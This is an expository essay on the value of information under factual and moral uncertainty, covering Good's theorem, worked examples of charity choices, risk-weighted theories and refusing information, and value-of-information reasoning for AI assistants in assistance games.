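The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967 that this quantity is never negative when the information is free. Let a* be the option that is best now. Whatever the answer e turns out to be, the best option in light of e is at least as good as a* in light of e:

maxₐ E[W(a) | e] ≥ E[W(a*) | e]

If we multiply both sides by P(e) and sum over the answers, the left side becomes the expected value of deciding after learning. The right side becomes E[W(a*)], the value of deciding now, because an option's values after the various answers average out to its present value, as in the first two rows of Alice's table. Deciding after learning is therefore at least as good as deciding now, and strictly better if there is some chance that the answer would make a* no longer the best option. If no answer would change the choice, the information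 has no value, apart from benefits the formula leaves out, such as peace of mind.

Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything a bettor knows about the race. Ayer asked why the bettor should use the second probability if each is correct relative to its evidence. Good answered that a bettor who uses more evidence can expect to do at least as well as one who uses less. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) traces the argument to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Hosiasson.

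Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note first printed sixty years after his death, had already proved a version of this result for a single unknown proposition. He treated the agent's best expected value as a function of its credence in the proposition and showed that the curve bends upward. Learning moves the credence to one of two points on either side of its starting value. The expected value after learning lies on the straight line joining the curve at those two points, and the value of the information is the height of that line above the curve at the starting credence.

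The theorem is about expectations. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, stresses that evidence can be true and still lead someone to a worse choice than she would have made without it. Alice's source has a 2% chance of sending her to the restaurant when the impartial theory is correct, in which case she would lose 9. She should accept this risk because the source has a 72% chance of correctly sending her there, in which case she would gain 2.

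Good's proof also assumes that learning changes nothing except the agent's credences, that the agent updates them properly, and that it then acts on them. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader who would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography. Looking up the villain first would spoil the novel's suspense and lead her to choose the biography, so she is right to refuse the free information. Similarly, if reading about malaria would lower the meal's worth under the partial theory from 4 to 3, a perfectly reliable source would be worth only 0.8 to Alice. London and Mohseni point out that learning can also do harm through other people's reactions to it. A foundation known to be rethinking its priorities might lose a partner.

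Proper updating requires more than applying Bayes' rule to whatever one learns. Pettigrew assumes that the possible pieces of evidence form a *partition*, so that exactly one of them is true in any situation, and gives an example where they do not. Someone is betting on whether a number from 1 to 4 is odd or even, which are equally likely, and looking only rules out the number two places away. If the number is 1, looking leaves her with 1, 2 and 4, so she thinks it is probably even and bets accordingly. The other numbers mislead her in the same way, so she always loses the bet if she looks. She overlooks that she would have ruled out 3 only if the number was 1. A reader of a campaign leaflet could make a similar mistake, because a good argument for cage-free eggs is weak evidence if the leaflet would have contained an equally good one whether or not hens matter.

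Information is worth nothing to an agent that won't act on it. MacAskill and colleagues mention an ice-cream seller who is too lazy to rent a stall in any weather and so has no use for a forecast. Likewise, research on animal ethics would be worthless to a foundation whose board would veto any grant for animals. Even for an agent that meets all these conditions, the theorem may not apply to every normative question. *The Value of Normative Information* (Russell 2021) argues that someone unsure how much risk to take can have reason to refuse an answer.

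### Malaria nets or cage-free hens

In MacAskill and colleagues' main example, the head of a foundation has $10 million to give and 1% credence that better conditions for farmed hens matter morally. She expects every $100 spent on malaria nets to provide one *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY), an extra year of life in very good health. She expects every $100 spent on campaigns for cage-free eggs to let 3,800 hens live outside cages for about a year each. She is certain that only consequences matter. If the hens' conditions matter at all, keeping one hen out of a cage is worth a hundredth of a QALY.

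The nets are worth 100,000 QALYs. The campaigns would reach 380 million hens, which is worth 3.8 million QALYs if hens matter and nothing if they don't, for an expected value of 38,000. If she has to decide now, she should buy the nets.

Now suppose she could first learn for certain whether hens matter. There is a 99% chance that they don't, in which case she buys the nets as planned and gains nothing. If they do (a 1% chance), she funds the campaigns instead and gains 3.8 million − 100,000 = 3.7 million QALYs. The information is therefore worth 0.01 × 3.7 million = 37,000 QALYs. At $100 per QALY, she should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million for it on top of the $10 million, or about $2.7 million (27%) if the money had to come out of the $10 million.

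A fixed-mixture agent with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 would pay nothing, because it values the campaigns at 38,000 QALYs whatever it hears.

The information is worth at most $3.7 million, and its price could be much lower. Its value grows with the size of the decision, while the cost of reading a literature does not. A household with $1,000 to give and the same credences should pay at most $370 for certainty, which would not cover many hours of research. The argument is therefore strongest for large donors and governments, but MacAskill and colleagues observe that they almost never pay for moral research. They estimate that the world spends less than 0.05% of its income on the question of what we ought to do, a rough upper bound based partly on Britain's public funding for the humanities and social sciences.

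### When the answer may be wrong

Nobody can buy certainty about animal ethics. A more realistic option for the foundation head is to find out what most philosophers think. Let h be the probability of a favourable verdict if hens matter, and f the probability of a favourable verdict if they don't. If she switches to the campaigns after a favourable verdict, she gains 3.7 million QALYs with probability 0.01h and loses 100,000 with probability 0.99f. The verdict is therefore worth

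37,000h − 99,000f

QALYs. If this is negative, she should ignore the verdict, which is then worth nothing.

MacAskill and colleagues assume that both kinds of error are equally likely. With reliability q, h is q and f is 1 − q, so the formula becomes 136,000q − 99,000:

| Reliability | Chance of a favourable verdict | Credence that hens matter after it | Value in QALYs | Value in money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
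| 100% | 1% | 100% | 37,000 | $3.7 million |
| 90% | 10.8% | 8.3% | 23,400 | $2.34 million |
| 75% | 25.5% | 2.9% | 3,000 | $300,000 |
| 70% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0 | $0 |

The book gives 23,263 and 2,989 QALYs for the middle two rows because it rounds the credences before multiplying. The two values are about 19% and 2.9% of a fixed $10 million.

The verdict's value falls to zero when its reliability drops to 99/136, or about 73%. The campaigns become the better grant once her credence that hens matter exceeds 100,000/3,800,000, or about 2.6%. Ramsey's curve is flat at 100,000 QALYs up to that point and rises steeply after it. A verdict that is 70% reliable moves her credence from 1% to either 2.3% or 0.4%. Both lie on the flat part, so she buys the nets either way. She should still update on the verdict, but she should not pay for it if this is the only decision it will inform and the only verdict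 she will get.

False alarms reduce the value of a verdict more than missed discoveries do here, because the foundation head starts out nearly sure that hens don't matter. If a very cautious community of philosophers never raised a false alarm but recognized only 30% of the cases in which a neglected group matters, its verdict would be worth 11,100 QALYs. A more adventurous community that recognized every such case, but raised a false alarm in 40% of the cases in which the group doesn't matter, would be of no use to her, even though its two accuracy rates average 80% and the cautious community's average only 65%. MacAskill and colleagues leave open which kind of error philosophers are more prone to.

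### Two weak verdicts

MacAskill and colleagues price one verdict at a time. The following calculation is not in their book but uses their numbers. Suppose the foundation head can get verdicts from two independent sources, each 70% reliable. If hens matter, both verdicts are favourable with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If hens don't matter, both are favourable with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Two favourable verdicts raise her credence to 5.2%, which is enough for her to switch, while a split decision leaves it at 1%. The pair is therefore worth

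37,000 × 0.49 − 99,000 × 0.09 = 9,220

The two verdicts together are worth $922,000, although either alone is worth nothing, because a single favourable verdict brings her credence to 2.3%, just short of the 2.6% she needs. After one favourable verdict, a second is worth about 30,300 QALYs.

London and Mohseni prove a counterpart of Good's theorem for reflection on one's own values. Free reflection has positive expected value if someone thinks that different versions of an option might differ in worth, because distinguishing them lets her pick the best one instead of accepting their average. When reflection has a cost and the gains shrink from each step to the next, they show that she should continue as long as the next step's expected gain covers its cost. The foundation head's gains don't shrink. The first verdict adds nothing and the second adds 9,220 QALYs, so she would never start if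 she applied the rule one verdict at a time. She has to value a whole plan of inquiry, such as "get one verdict, and get a second if the first is favourable".

The result also assumes that the two sources are independent, which they may not be, since philosophers read one another. If there is a 50% chance that the second source repeats the first, the pair is worth only 2,710 QALYs. If that chance exceeds about 71%, the pair is worth nothing.

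### How reliable is moral inquiry?

The foundation head doesn't know whether philosophers are right 90%, 75% or 70% of the time, and on these numbers the answer determines whether she should spend millions or nothing. To value a single verdict, she can use her average estimate of their reliability. If she thinks philosophers are equally likely to be 90% reliable or no better than a coin toss, a single verdict counts as 70% reliable and is worth nothing to her. Two verdicts from philosophers with the same unknown reliability are worth 6,740 QALYs, less than the 9,220 that two verdicts would be worth from sources she knows to be 70% reliable, because both verdicts could come from a worthless method.

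She would gain more by finding out how reliable the method is. With probability 1/2 she would learn that it is 90% reliable and then buy a verdict worth 23,400 QALYs, so the test and the verdict together are worth 11,700 QALYs. But it's hard to see what the test could be. We could look at how soon philosophers came to oppose slavery or the subjection of women, which would give us something like a track record, but this treats today's moral views as correct. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be very surprising if our generation were the first to have even broadly the right views. They cite the enormous influence of Locke, Mill, Marx and others as a reason to expect moral philosophy to matter in practice. That is a fair reply to someone who doubts that philosophy changes anything, but it doesn't show that influential philosophers tend to be right, and Locke and Marx could not both have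 been right about property.

A person's history of changing her mind is another possible guide to the value of moral information. MacAskill and colleagues suggest multiplying the chance that further study would justifiably change her view by how much her decision would improve if it did. In reply to Tarsney's objection about overconfidence, they accept that people often overreact to new moral considerations. But they point out that overconfidence can also stop people from changing their minds when they should, as can self-interest, conformity and attachment to the status quo. They also argue that anyone who studies moral philosophy encounters more arguments than she otherwise would, and that some views, such as that it is wrong to eat factory-farmed meat, are much more common among philosophers than among the public.

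The reply makes it plausible that most people would learn something from studying ethics. But it doesn't help the foundation head decide between 75% and 70%, and the value drops from $300,000 at 75% to nothing at 70%. The views philosophers tend to hold on eating meat are evidence about whether it is wrong only if philosophers are reliable, and she wanted to know whether they are.

Bayes' rule offers a partial check on overconfidence. A Bayesian's expected credence after an update equals her credence before it, so the squares of the changes in her credence should add up, on average, to no more than p(1 − p), where p is her starting credence. If she starts at 0.5, the limit is 0.25. Someone who moves from 0.5 to 0.9, then to 0.2, then to 0.8 as she reads three books has a total of 1.01, about four times the limit. That could happen once by chance, but a person who often swings like this is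 overreacting to whatever she read last. She should assume further reading is worth less to her than her changes of mind suggest.

### How the scales affect the price

Even if the credences and the reliability are right, the figures also depend on how the theories' scales are matched. MacAskill and colleagues stipulate that a human QALY has the same value whether or not hens matter, but elsewhere in the book they explain that such views can be matched in more than one way. Someone who comes to believe that chickens count as much as humans could raise chickens to the level she had assigned to humans, or lower humans to the level she had assigned to chickens. In their example, the wrongness of eating a chicken is 9,900 with the first method and 0.99 with the second.

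The choice of method can matter more than anything else in the calculation. If benefits to both humans and hens were worth only a tenth as much under the foundation head's pro-hen view, certainty would be worth 3,700 QALYs instead of 37,000, and a single verdict would have to be more than 96% reliable to be worth anything.

The effect is even larger in the book's second example. Sophie can become an aid worker and save 100 lives in poor countries, or a lawyer and improve the lives of 22 relatives by 30% each. She is 95% confident that benefits to her family matter a hundred times as much as equal benefits to strangers, and 5% confident that they matter equally. MacAskill and colleagues hold the value of benefiting her family constant across the two views. Law then has an expected value of 660 units, and aid work 595. Learning the truth is worth 467 units, because there is a 5% chance that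 she would switch to aid work and gain 9,340. If she had forty years to divide between studying ethics and working, she should be willing to spend up to 41% of them, or more than sixteen years, finding out which view is right.

They add that this is the value of certainty, not the time she should spend studying, since a few years might teach her most of what she needs. If people achieve more late in their careers, the years she gives up are also worth more than the average year.

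Suppose instead that we hold the value of benefiting strangers constant. The equal-weight view then implies that Sophie's family matters less than she thought, not that strangers matter more. Aid work is worth 100 units under both views, while law is worth 6.6 under the equal-weight view and 660 under the other. Learning the truth is now worth 0.05 × (100 − 6.6) = 4.67 units, so Sophie should give up at most about three and a half months to learn it. Her credences and the facts about both careers have not changed.

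Sophie could treat the matching itself as uncertain. If she divides her 5% credence in the equal-weight view equally between its two versions, certainty is worth about 236 units, or almost eleven of her forty years. Nearly all of this comes from the higher-stakes version. MacAskill and colleagues find it somewhat plausible that the higher-stakes version should dominate in such cases, but they become wary when a person's credence in it is very small. Even if Sophie had only 0.1% credence in that version and 4.9% in the low-stakes one, about ten months of study would be justified.

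## Can it be rational to refuse moral information?

Good's proof that free information never lowers expected value assumes that the agent ought to maximize expected value. Some philosophers doubt this because they think a rational person may give extra weight to bad outcomes, and so may prefer a safe option to a gamble that is better on average. Russell considers someone who doesn't know which view is right and has the chance to ask.

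Rita can keep her sticker or trade it for a gamble that wins her a coffee mug if a fair coin lands heads. The mug is worth 96 to her, the sticker 32, and having neither 0. Under *expected utility theory*, the gamble is worth the average, 48, so she should take it. Under a version of *risk-weighted expected utility theory*, a possible gain is weighted by the square of its probability. The gamble is worth ¼ × 96 = 24, so she should keep the sticker. Rita has credence 1/2 in each theory. An oracle offers to tell her for free which is correct, and she knows that she would follow the answer.

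| Option | Expected utility theory | Risk-weighted theory | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 48 | 24 | 36 |
| Pass | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Ask the oracle | 40 | 22 | 31 |

If Rita asks, she has a 1/4 chance of getting the mug, a 1/2 chance of keeping the sticker and a 1/4 chance of getting nothing, for an expected value of 40. With squared probabilities, her 3/4 chance of at least the sticker contributes 9/16 × 32 = 18, and her 1/4 chance of the mug adds 1/16 × 64 = 4, for a total of 22.

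Expected choiceworthiness therefore ranks asking last. Gambling scores higher than asking under both theories, so any rule that prefers an option whenever every theory scores it higher also rejects the oracle. Such rules include following one's most probable theory and several voting procedures that philosophers have proposed. Even expected utility theory counts against asking here, since Rita might hear that the theory is false and stop following it. An agent with this attitude would avoid a question because the answer might change its goal.

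### Scoring a plan only where the theory is true

The 40 in the table is the average of two cases. If expected utility theory is correct, the oracle tells Rita to take the gamble, which is worth 48. If the risk-weighted theory is correct, the oracle tells her to pass, which is worth 32. By expected utility theory, passing is 16 worse than gambling, but in this case that theory is false and passing is the right choice. Russell sees no reason to use a theory to evaluate cases in which it is false.

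His alternative is *expected conditional choiceworthiness*. It scores an option A under each theory on the assumption that this theory is correct, and then weights the scores by credence:

Σᵢ Cᵢ Vᵢ(A | theory i is correct)

The assumption doesn't change the scores for gambling and passing, which remain 36 and 32. Asking scores 48 if expected utility theory is correct and 32 if the risk-weighted theory is, for an average of 40, so it is now the best option. The average only makes sense if the two theories share a scale. Harris (2021), in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, argues that theories of risk do, because they assign the same value to any certain outcome.

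The unconditional rule leads to the same mistake the fixed-mixture agent made with theories A and B. It uses the overall probabilities of the two answers, so "look, then follow the answer" scores 6 under A and 4 under B. The weighted average is 5.2, the same figure the fixed-mixture agent got before the deduction for looking. Under the conditional rule, the plan scores 10 under each theory, so the learning agent's formula is a case of expected conditional choiceworthiness.

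The foundation head's calculations were also conditional, although MacAskill and colleagues state their rule unconditionally. Suppose she could learn for free and with certainty whether hens matter. The unconditional score for learning this is 0.01 × 3.8 million + 0.99 × 100,000 = 137,000 QALYs under the pro-hen view and 99,000 under the other view. The weighted average is 99,380, which is 620 less than she gets by buying the nets immediately. Under the unconditional rule, she should therefore refuse information that is worth 37,000 QALYs.

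Podgorski's *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem* (2020) had already reached the same diagnosis using a different argument. An angel brings Heloise a box and truthfully tells her that opening it will do something good. The box holds one of two creatures. Releasing the first is worth 1 under theory A and −2 under theory B, and releasing the second is worth −2 under A and 1 under B. Heloise has credence 1/2 in each theory, so she also considers the two creatures equally likely. Opening the box therefore has an unconditional score of ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −0.5 under either theory. A box from a devil, who truthfully promises something bad, gets the same score. The conditional scores are 1 for the angel's box and −2 for the devil's.

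Heloise has the same credences about the creatures and the same credences about the theories in both cases. The cases differ only in how the two sets of credences are connected, so any rule that considers each set separately will treat the boxes alike. Such a connection can also arise without angels. If a wise friend spends her Saturdays on whatever cause is worthiest, a person's guess about where to find her depends on which cause he thinks is worthiest.

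Podgorski uses the boxes mainly against philosophers like Harman, who think moral credences should play no role in decisions. On their view, Heloise has to treat the two boxes alike. One could reply that a fully rational person would already know the true theory, and so would know what is in the box. Podgorski answers that ethics is hard and that people who get it wrong need not be irrational. This seems right, and the reply would also imply that no rational person has a use for moral information.

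Under the conditional rule, it can be rational to refuse moral information when getting it might be wrong. In another of Podgorski's cases, Huck is confident that property rights are inviolable, and his friend Tom is a hedonistic utilitarian. Tom proposes to settle the matter by stealing a neighbour's book, which they both believe contains all the moral truths. Huck thinks his view is very probably correct, and if it is, the theft is a serious wrong. He should therefore refuse, even if Tom is in fact right.

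### What always valuing the truth requires

Russell proves that the conditional approach is the only one that always respects the value of normative information, provided the theories rank all options and assign no infinite values. An agent that is always willing to learn the complete normative truth must rank options by combining the theories' conditional verdicts, and an improvement in one theory's verdict must never lower an option's rank. Conversely, any agent that ranks options this way is always willing to learn the complete normative truth.

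This leaves open how to combine the theories' verdicts. Rita could give extra weight to whichever theory rates an option worse and still have reason to ask the oracle. But if asking must be strictly better whenever it might improve her choice, she cannot follow only the theory she finds most probable. When that theory is indifferent between two options, the other theories must be able to break the tie.

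An oracle might also reveal only part of the truth, such as whether the first of three theories is correct. Russell shows that if an agent must value partial answers as well, it has to assign each option one number per theory and maximize the sum. Expected conditional choiceworthiness works this way, but so do other rules. The numbers have to preserve each theory's ranking of the options, but they need not come from the theory itself, and their weights need not equal the agent's credences.

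An agent could therefore follow such a rule even if its moral theories had no common scale, but it would still need a source for the numbers. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, suggests using the agent's own desires. The agent asks how much it would want each option if a given theory were true, and weights the answers by its credences. It can do this even for the Ten Commandments, which forbid acts without specifying how bad they are. The drawback is that the agent's decision now depends partly on how much it cares about morality compared with other things. Makins accepts this because he treats the problem as one of instrumental rationality.

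### When valuing moral truth means refusing facts

Russell shows that if risk aversion might be rational, an agent cannot always welcome both moral truths and ordinary facts.

Rico is undecided between the same two theories and follows the conditional approach. He can pass and receive 23, or he can take a gamble whose outcome depends on two coin flips and on which theory is correct. If expected utility theory is correct, the gamble gives him 23 however the coins land. If the risk-weighted theory is correct, it gives him 96 for two heads, 0 for heads and then tails, and 32 if the first coin lands tails. Before choosing, Rico can find out for free how the first coin landed.

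| Option | If expected utility theory is correct | If the risk-weighted theory is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 23 | 23 |
| Gamble, knowing neither flip | 23 | 22 |
| Gamble, knowing the first coin landed heads | 23 | 24 |
| Gamble, knowing the first coin landed tails | 23 | 32 |

Without information, Rico should pass, because the gamble is no better than passing under one theory and worse under the other. Once he knows how the first coin landed, he should gamble, whichever side came up. He can foresee this, so he knows that finding out about the coin would have the same result as committing to the gamble now. That is worse than passing, so he should refuse the information.

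The risk-weighted score rises after either result because squaring probabilities gives outcomes different weights when a gamble is resolved in stages. Taken as a whole, the gamble has a 1/4 chance of paying nothing, and that outcome gets a weight of 7/16. Its weight is 3/4 after heads and 0 after tails, for an average of 6/16. The weight on 96 rises from 1/16 to an average of 2/16. So by his present standards, Rico will take too much risk once he has learned the result.

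Risk-weighted theories can lead even people who are certain of them to refuse free factual information. Harris cites results by Blackwell, Good and Wakker which together show that only people who maximize expected utility accept such information in every case. The philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends risk-weighted theory, thinks some refusals are reasonable, because information can lead someone to a choice that looked worse beforehand. Russell adds that people who merely think such a theory might be right can also end up refusing.

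The effect can be very small. Under expected conditional choiceworthiness, the value to Rico of finding out about the coin is −1 unit times his credence in the risk-weighted theory. He should give up as much as 0.5 units to avoid the information if his credence is 1/2, and as much as 0.01 units if it is 0.01. Russell's argument shows that the conflict arises at any credence above zero, not that it is large. But the conflict grows with the stakes, because higher stakes make information with negative value even less attractive, as Harris points out.

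Russell describes three responses without choosing between them. We could give up the principle that normative information is always worth having. We could keep it and accept that uncertain people should sometimes avoid facts. Or we could conclude that each principle undermines the other, which would make theories that permit avoiding information more attractive.

The conflict depends on a risk-averse theory, so it doesn't arise in much of moral uncertainty. An agent can welcome both factual and moral information if it takes maximizing expected value for granted and its candidate theories disagree only about how good outcomes are. The foundation head is in this position, and so is a learning agent that is unsure which reward function is right.

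### Learning by drawing finer distinctions

London and Mohseni reach a more optimistic conclusion about another kind of learning. Their agent splits one of her options into finer ones, as the arborist and the baker did with their orange, without being told which theory is correct.

Suppose she splits option A into two finer options. Let u₁ and u₂ be the values she will assign to them after reflection, and let q be the probability that she would have ended up with the first if she had simply chosen A. The constraint that London and Mohseni place on her expectations, which they call a *reflection principle*, then becomes:

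U(A) = E[q u₁ + (1 − q) u₂]

They also assume that she thinks u₁ and u₂ might differ. The larger of two different numbers is always greater than a weighted average of them in which both have some weight. It follows that

E[max(u₁, u₂)] > U(A)

If A was her best option, refining it therefore has strictly positive expected value. Good's theorem only guarantees that free information doesn't lower expected value. The guarantee for refinement is stronger because refining A gives her more options to choose from.

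A donor might value a gift to a charity at 10 without having considered which of its two programmes to support. If she reflects, she will find that one programme is worth 14 and the other 6. She can't yet say which is better, and without reflection she would be equally likely to pick either. Reflection therefore raises the expected value of her gift from 10 to 14. If she would have picked the better programme 90% of the time anyway, the expected value is already 13.2, and reflection adds only 0.8. If the charity decides how to spend the money, reflection adds nothing, because she can't act on what she learns.

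Finer distinctions can also make it unnecessary to weigh one value against another. Someone deciding whether to tell a friend an unwelcome truth might score telling him 8 for honesty and 2 for compassion, and silence 3 and 6. She then distinguishes telling him bluntly in company from telling him gently in private. Both score 8 for honesty, but the blunt option scores −3 for compassion and the gentle one scores 7. Telling him gently is better than silence on both values, so she can choose it without deciding how much honesty matters relative to compassion. London and Mohseni prove that refinement has some chance of revealing such an option. But they assume that the agent gives some probability to outcomes in which one exists, so we can infer little from the theorem about how often people can expect to avoid weighing their values this way.

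London and Mohseni extend the argument to conflicts between two parties. In a *zero-sum game*, the players' combined payoff is always zero, and free information can backfire because the opponent reacts to it. They start from such a game with two options per player and let one player split an option into two variants. If both players turn out to prefer the same variant, the other goes unused, and both players tend to gain. If they prefer different variants, their combined payoff is still at least zero on average. The expected combined payoff is therefore above zero in the equilibrium that is best for the two together.

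This requires that the game might turn out not to be zero-sum, which excludes chess and poker. The proof also assumes that the players share beliefs about what refinement may reveal, and that a discovery that is good for one isn't, on average, bad for the other. That last assumption could easily fail in a real conflict, since one side may look more closely and find a better way to hurt the other. The theorem is also about the combined payoff, so it doesn't show that the player who reflects will benefit.

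London and Mohseni argue that whenever two similarly placed bargainers might care about the parts of a good in different proportions, both should expect to gain from distinguishing the parts. Their result uses the *Nash bargaining solution*, the agreement that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over having no deal. If the arborist and the baker can only divide the orange as a whole, each gets half, worth 1/2. If they can divide the seeds and rind separately, and the arborist cares only about the seeds and the baker only about the rind, each can take everything they want, worth 1. The gains from distinguishing the parts are largest when each part matters to one party to the same degree that it doesn't matter to the other.

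The orange example is sound, but the general proof has a gap. It relies on the claim that a larger set of possible agreements never lowers either party's payoff under Nash's solution. Suppose the best deal available gives each party 0.75, and a new one appears that gives the first party 1 and the second 0.7. The product of their payoffs rises from about 0.56 to 0.7, so Nash's solution selects the new deal, and the second party's payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.7.

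### If reflection costs something or goes wrong

The reflection principle rules out expecting further thought to make an option look better or worse on average, but it doesn't ensure that an agent's new valuations are accurate. Suppose the donor's reflection identifies the better programme with probability r and otherwise swaps the two. She will assign 14 to one programme and 6 to the other whatever r is, so her valuations always average 10, as the principle requires. If she treats these valuations as accurate, she will credit reflection with a gain of 4, but her actual expected gain is 8r − 4. This is 2 if r is 0.75, zero if r is 0.5, and negative if r is lower.

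A donor who knew that r was 0.75 would discount her impressions and value the programmes at 12 and 8. The theorem would then give the correct gain of 2. The guarantee therefore holds for people who trust their reflections exactly as much as those reflections deserve. Someone who doesn't know how reliable her reflection is has the same problem that the foundation head has with philosophers. London and Mohseni also use ordinary expected values throughout, which assumes one answer to Rita's question.

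The assumption that refinement is free matters just as much. London and Mohseni summarize rational choice as "refine, then maximize", and they say that acting without refining is strictly dominated when their conditions hold. But each free refinement raises expected value again, so an agent that can always find another distinction worth drawing would never act. When refining lowers the agent's payoff, the agent has a reason to stop at some point, and refusing to refine can be rational. If reflection lowers the donor's payoff by 1 unit, it must identify the better programme more than 62.5% of the time to be worth starting.

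## When should an assistant ask, wait or act?

The foundation head and the donor could not tell how far to trust their sources. An assistant that works for one person is better placed, because that person usually knows what she wants and the assistant can watch or ask her. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defines this situation, which researchers now call an *assistance game*.

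A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). Here s is the state, aᴴ and aᴿ are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ is a parameter that selects one reward function from a set of candidates. θ is first drawn at random from a distribution that both players know, but only the person sees its value. At each step, both players see the state, act, and observe each other's action. The state then changes with probabilities that depend on both actions. The robot can base its actions on the states and actions it has seen, but not on θ, so the person's behaviour is its main evidence about the reward function.

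In an assistance game, the robot's objective is to maximize the person's reward throughout, and what it learns helps it do this better without changing the objective. If a robot instead copied the person's reward function, it could watch her every morning, infer that coffee has a high reward for her, and then make coffee for itself.

### Turning two players into one planner

The robot's problem becomes much simpler if we fix a model of the person, π(aᴴ | s, θ), which gives the probability of each of her actions under each candidate reward function. She is then part of the environment, and θ is a hidden feature of the state. When she acts, the robot updates its credences by Bayes' rule, with π as the likelihood, so it can plan over belief states. Asking a question is one more action, and its benefit comes entirely from the better choices it makes possible later. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw,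 Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) credits Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that finding the best response to a fixed model of the person is equivalent to solving a one-agent problem of this kind.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a robot that helps a person cook. She wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes). At each step, she and the robot can each prepare one unit of any ingredient. The robot can start with meat, which both recipes need. If she prepares bread in the meantime, the robot adds a second unit of bread, and if she prepares tomatoes, it adds more tomatoes. The robot does useful work while learning which meal she wants, without having to ask her.

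The plan depends on how she chooses her first ingredient. Both recipes also need bread, so someone who ignores the robot might start with bread whichever meal she wants. Someone who wants soup and knows that the robot is watching has a reason to start with tomatoes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which we can calculate the value of such teaching. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where all values of θ between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A robot that learned nothing would make 50 of each, for a reward of 50. If the person makes two of whichever item she prefers, the robot can make 90 of that item, which is worth 67.5 on average. No more evidence will arrive after the person's turn, so the robot can maximize the average reward function under its new credences.

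The person can do slightly better still by deliberately signalling her preferences. If θ is 0.52, making two paperclips earns her 1.04 and leads the robot to make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she earns 1, and a robot that takes her choice to mean she is nearly indifferent makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 to gain 3.2. This signal is worth sending when θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Averaged over all values of θ, it raises the total from 69 to about 69.3, so nearly all of the benefit in this example comes from the robot watching her without any deliberate signalling.

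Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the best pair of policies by imagining a coordinator who tells the robot what to do and gives the person a rule for what to do under each possible θ. This is again a one-agent problem, and it has a solution in which both players' actions depend only on θ, the state and the robot's credences. But the number of rules grows quickly with the number of recipes. If each player has four actions (three ingredients or nothing), the coordinator has 4² × 4 = 64 options at each step with two recipes, and more than four million with ten.

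Malik and colleagues removed most of these options. A plan for the robot already specifies how it will respond to each thing the person might do, so a planner can work out her best action for each recipe directly. The planner then has to choose only among the robot's four actions. Their method also works if the person makes mistakes, as long as her chance of taking an action depends on how good it is given the robot's plan, as it does in the Boltzmann model.

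The coordinator is a device for calculation. A real person has not agreed on rules with the robot beforehand, so a robot that expects the tomato signal will misread someone who starts with bread out of habit.

### Questions that matter for the next choice

An assistant does not need to learn the whole reward function before it acts. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, point out that nobody would be happy with a household robot that had to learn how its owner wants the walls painted before it would bake a cake. They suggest that a robot's questions should be relevant and timely. An assistant that weighs the value of information will ask such questions without a special rule, because an answer that cannot affect any coming choice is worth nothing. If an answer affects only a later choice, the assistant can usually wait until then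 to ask.

Another of their examples concerns a flight for Alice. She has said that she wants the shortest flight, but in the past she usually chose cheap ones. Her words suggest a reward function that subtracts 1 for each dollar and 9 for each hour, and her past choices suggest one that subtracts 9 for each dollar and 1 for each hour. If the assistant gives each credence 1/2, the flights (with the prices in the example) compare as follows:

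| Flight | Reward function from her words | Reward function from her past choices | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −50 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −35 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −50 |

If the assistant doesn't ask, it should book the five-hour flight, which neither reward function ranks first. If it asks and learns which reward function is right, it can book a flight worth −18 in either case. The answer therefore raises the expected reward by 17, and the assistant should ask unless the question bothers Alice more than that.

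The assistant might also be wrong to consider only two reward functions. Alice may have exaggerated, or her past choices may have reflected a tight budget. Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend also giving some credence to the reward functions in between, so that any of the four flights could be best. The assistant would then ask how much an hour is worth to her, not just whether price or time matters more.

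### Waiting for the answer

Often the person isn't available when the question comes up. Suppose the assistant is clearing out Alice's study while she is away for the day and finds a box of old letters. It has credence 0.9 that she wants them gone. Shredding them is worth 10 if she does and −50 if she doesn't, and keeping them is worth 0. If she wants them gone, waiting a day lowers the value of shredding them from 10 to 9.

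Shredding the letters now has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is better than keeping them for good. Waiting until Alice can decide is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1. Compared with shredding now, waiting avoids an expected loss of 5 but loses 0.9 to the delay. A fixed-mixture agent would shred the letters at once, because it values shredding them tomorrow at 8.1 − 5 = 3.1, whatever Alice says in the meantime.

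*Option value* is the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. It depends on how likely the answer is to arrive. If Alice gets in touch by tomorrow with probability p, and the assistant shreds the letters tomorrow if she hasn't, waiting is worth 3.1 + 5p. This is more than 4 if p is above 0.18.

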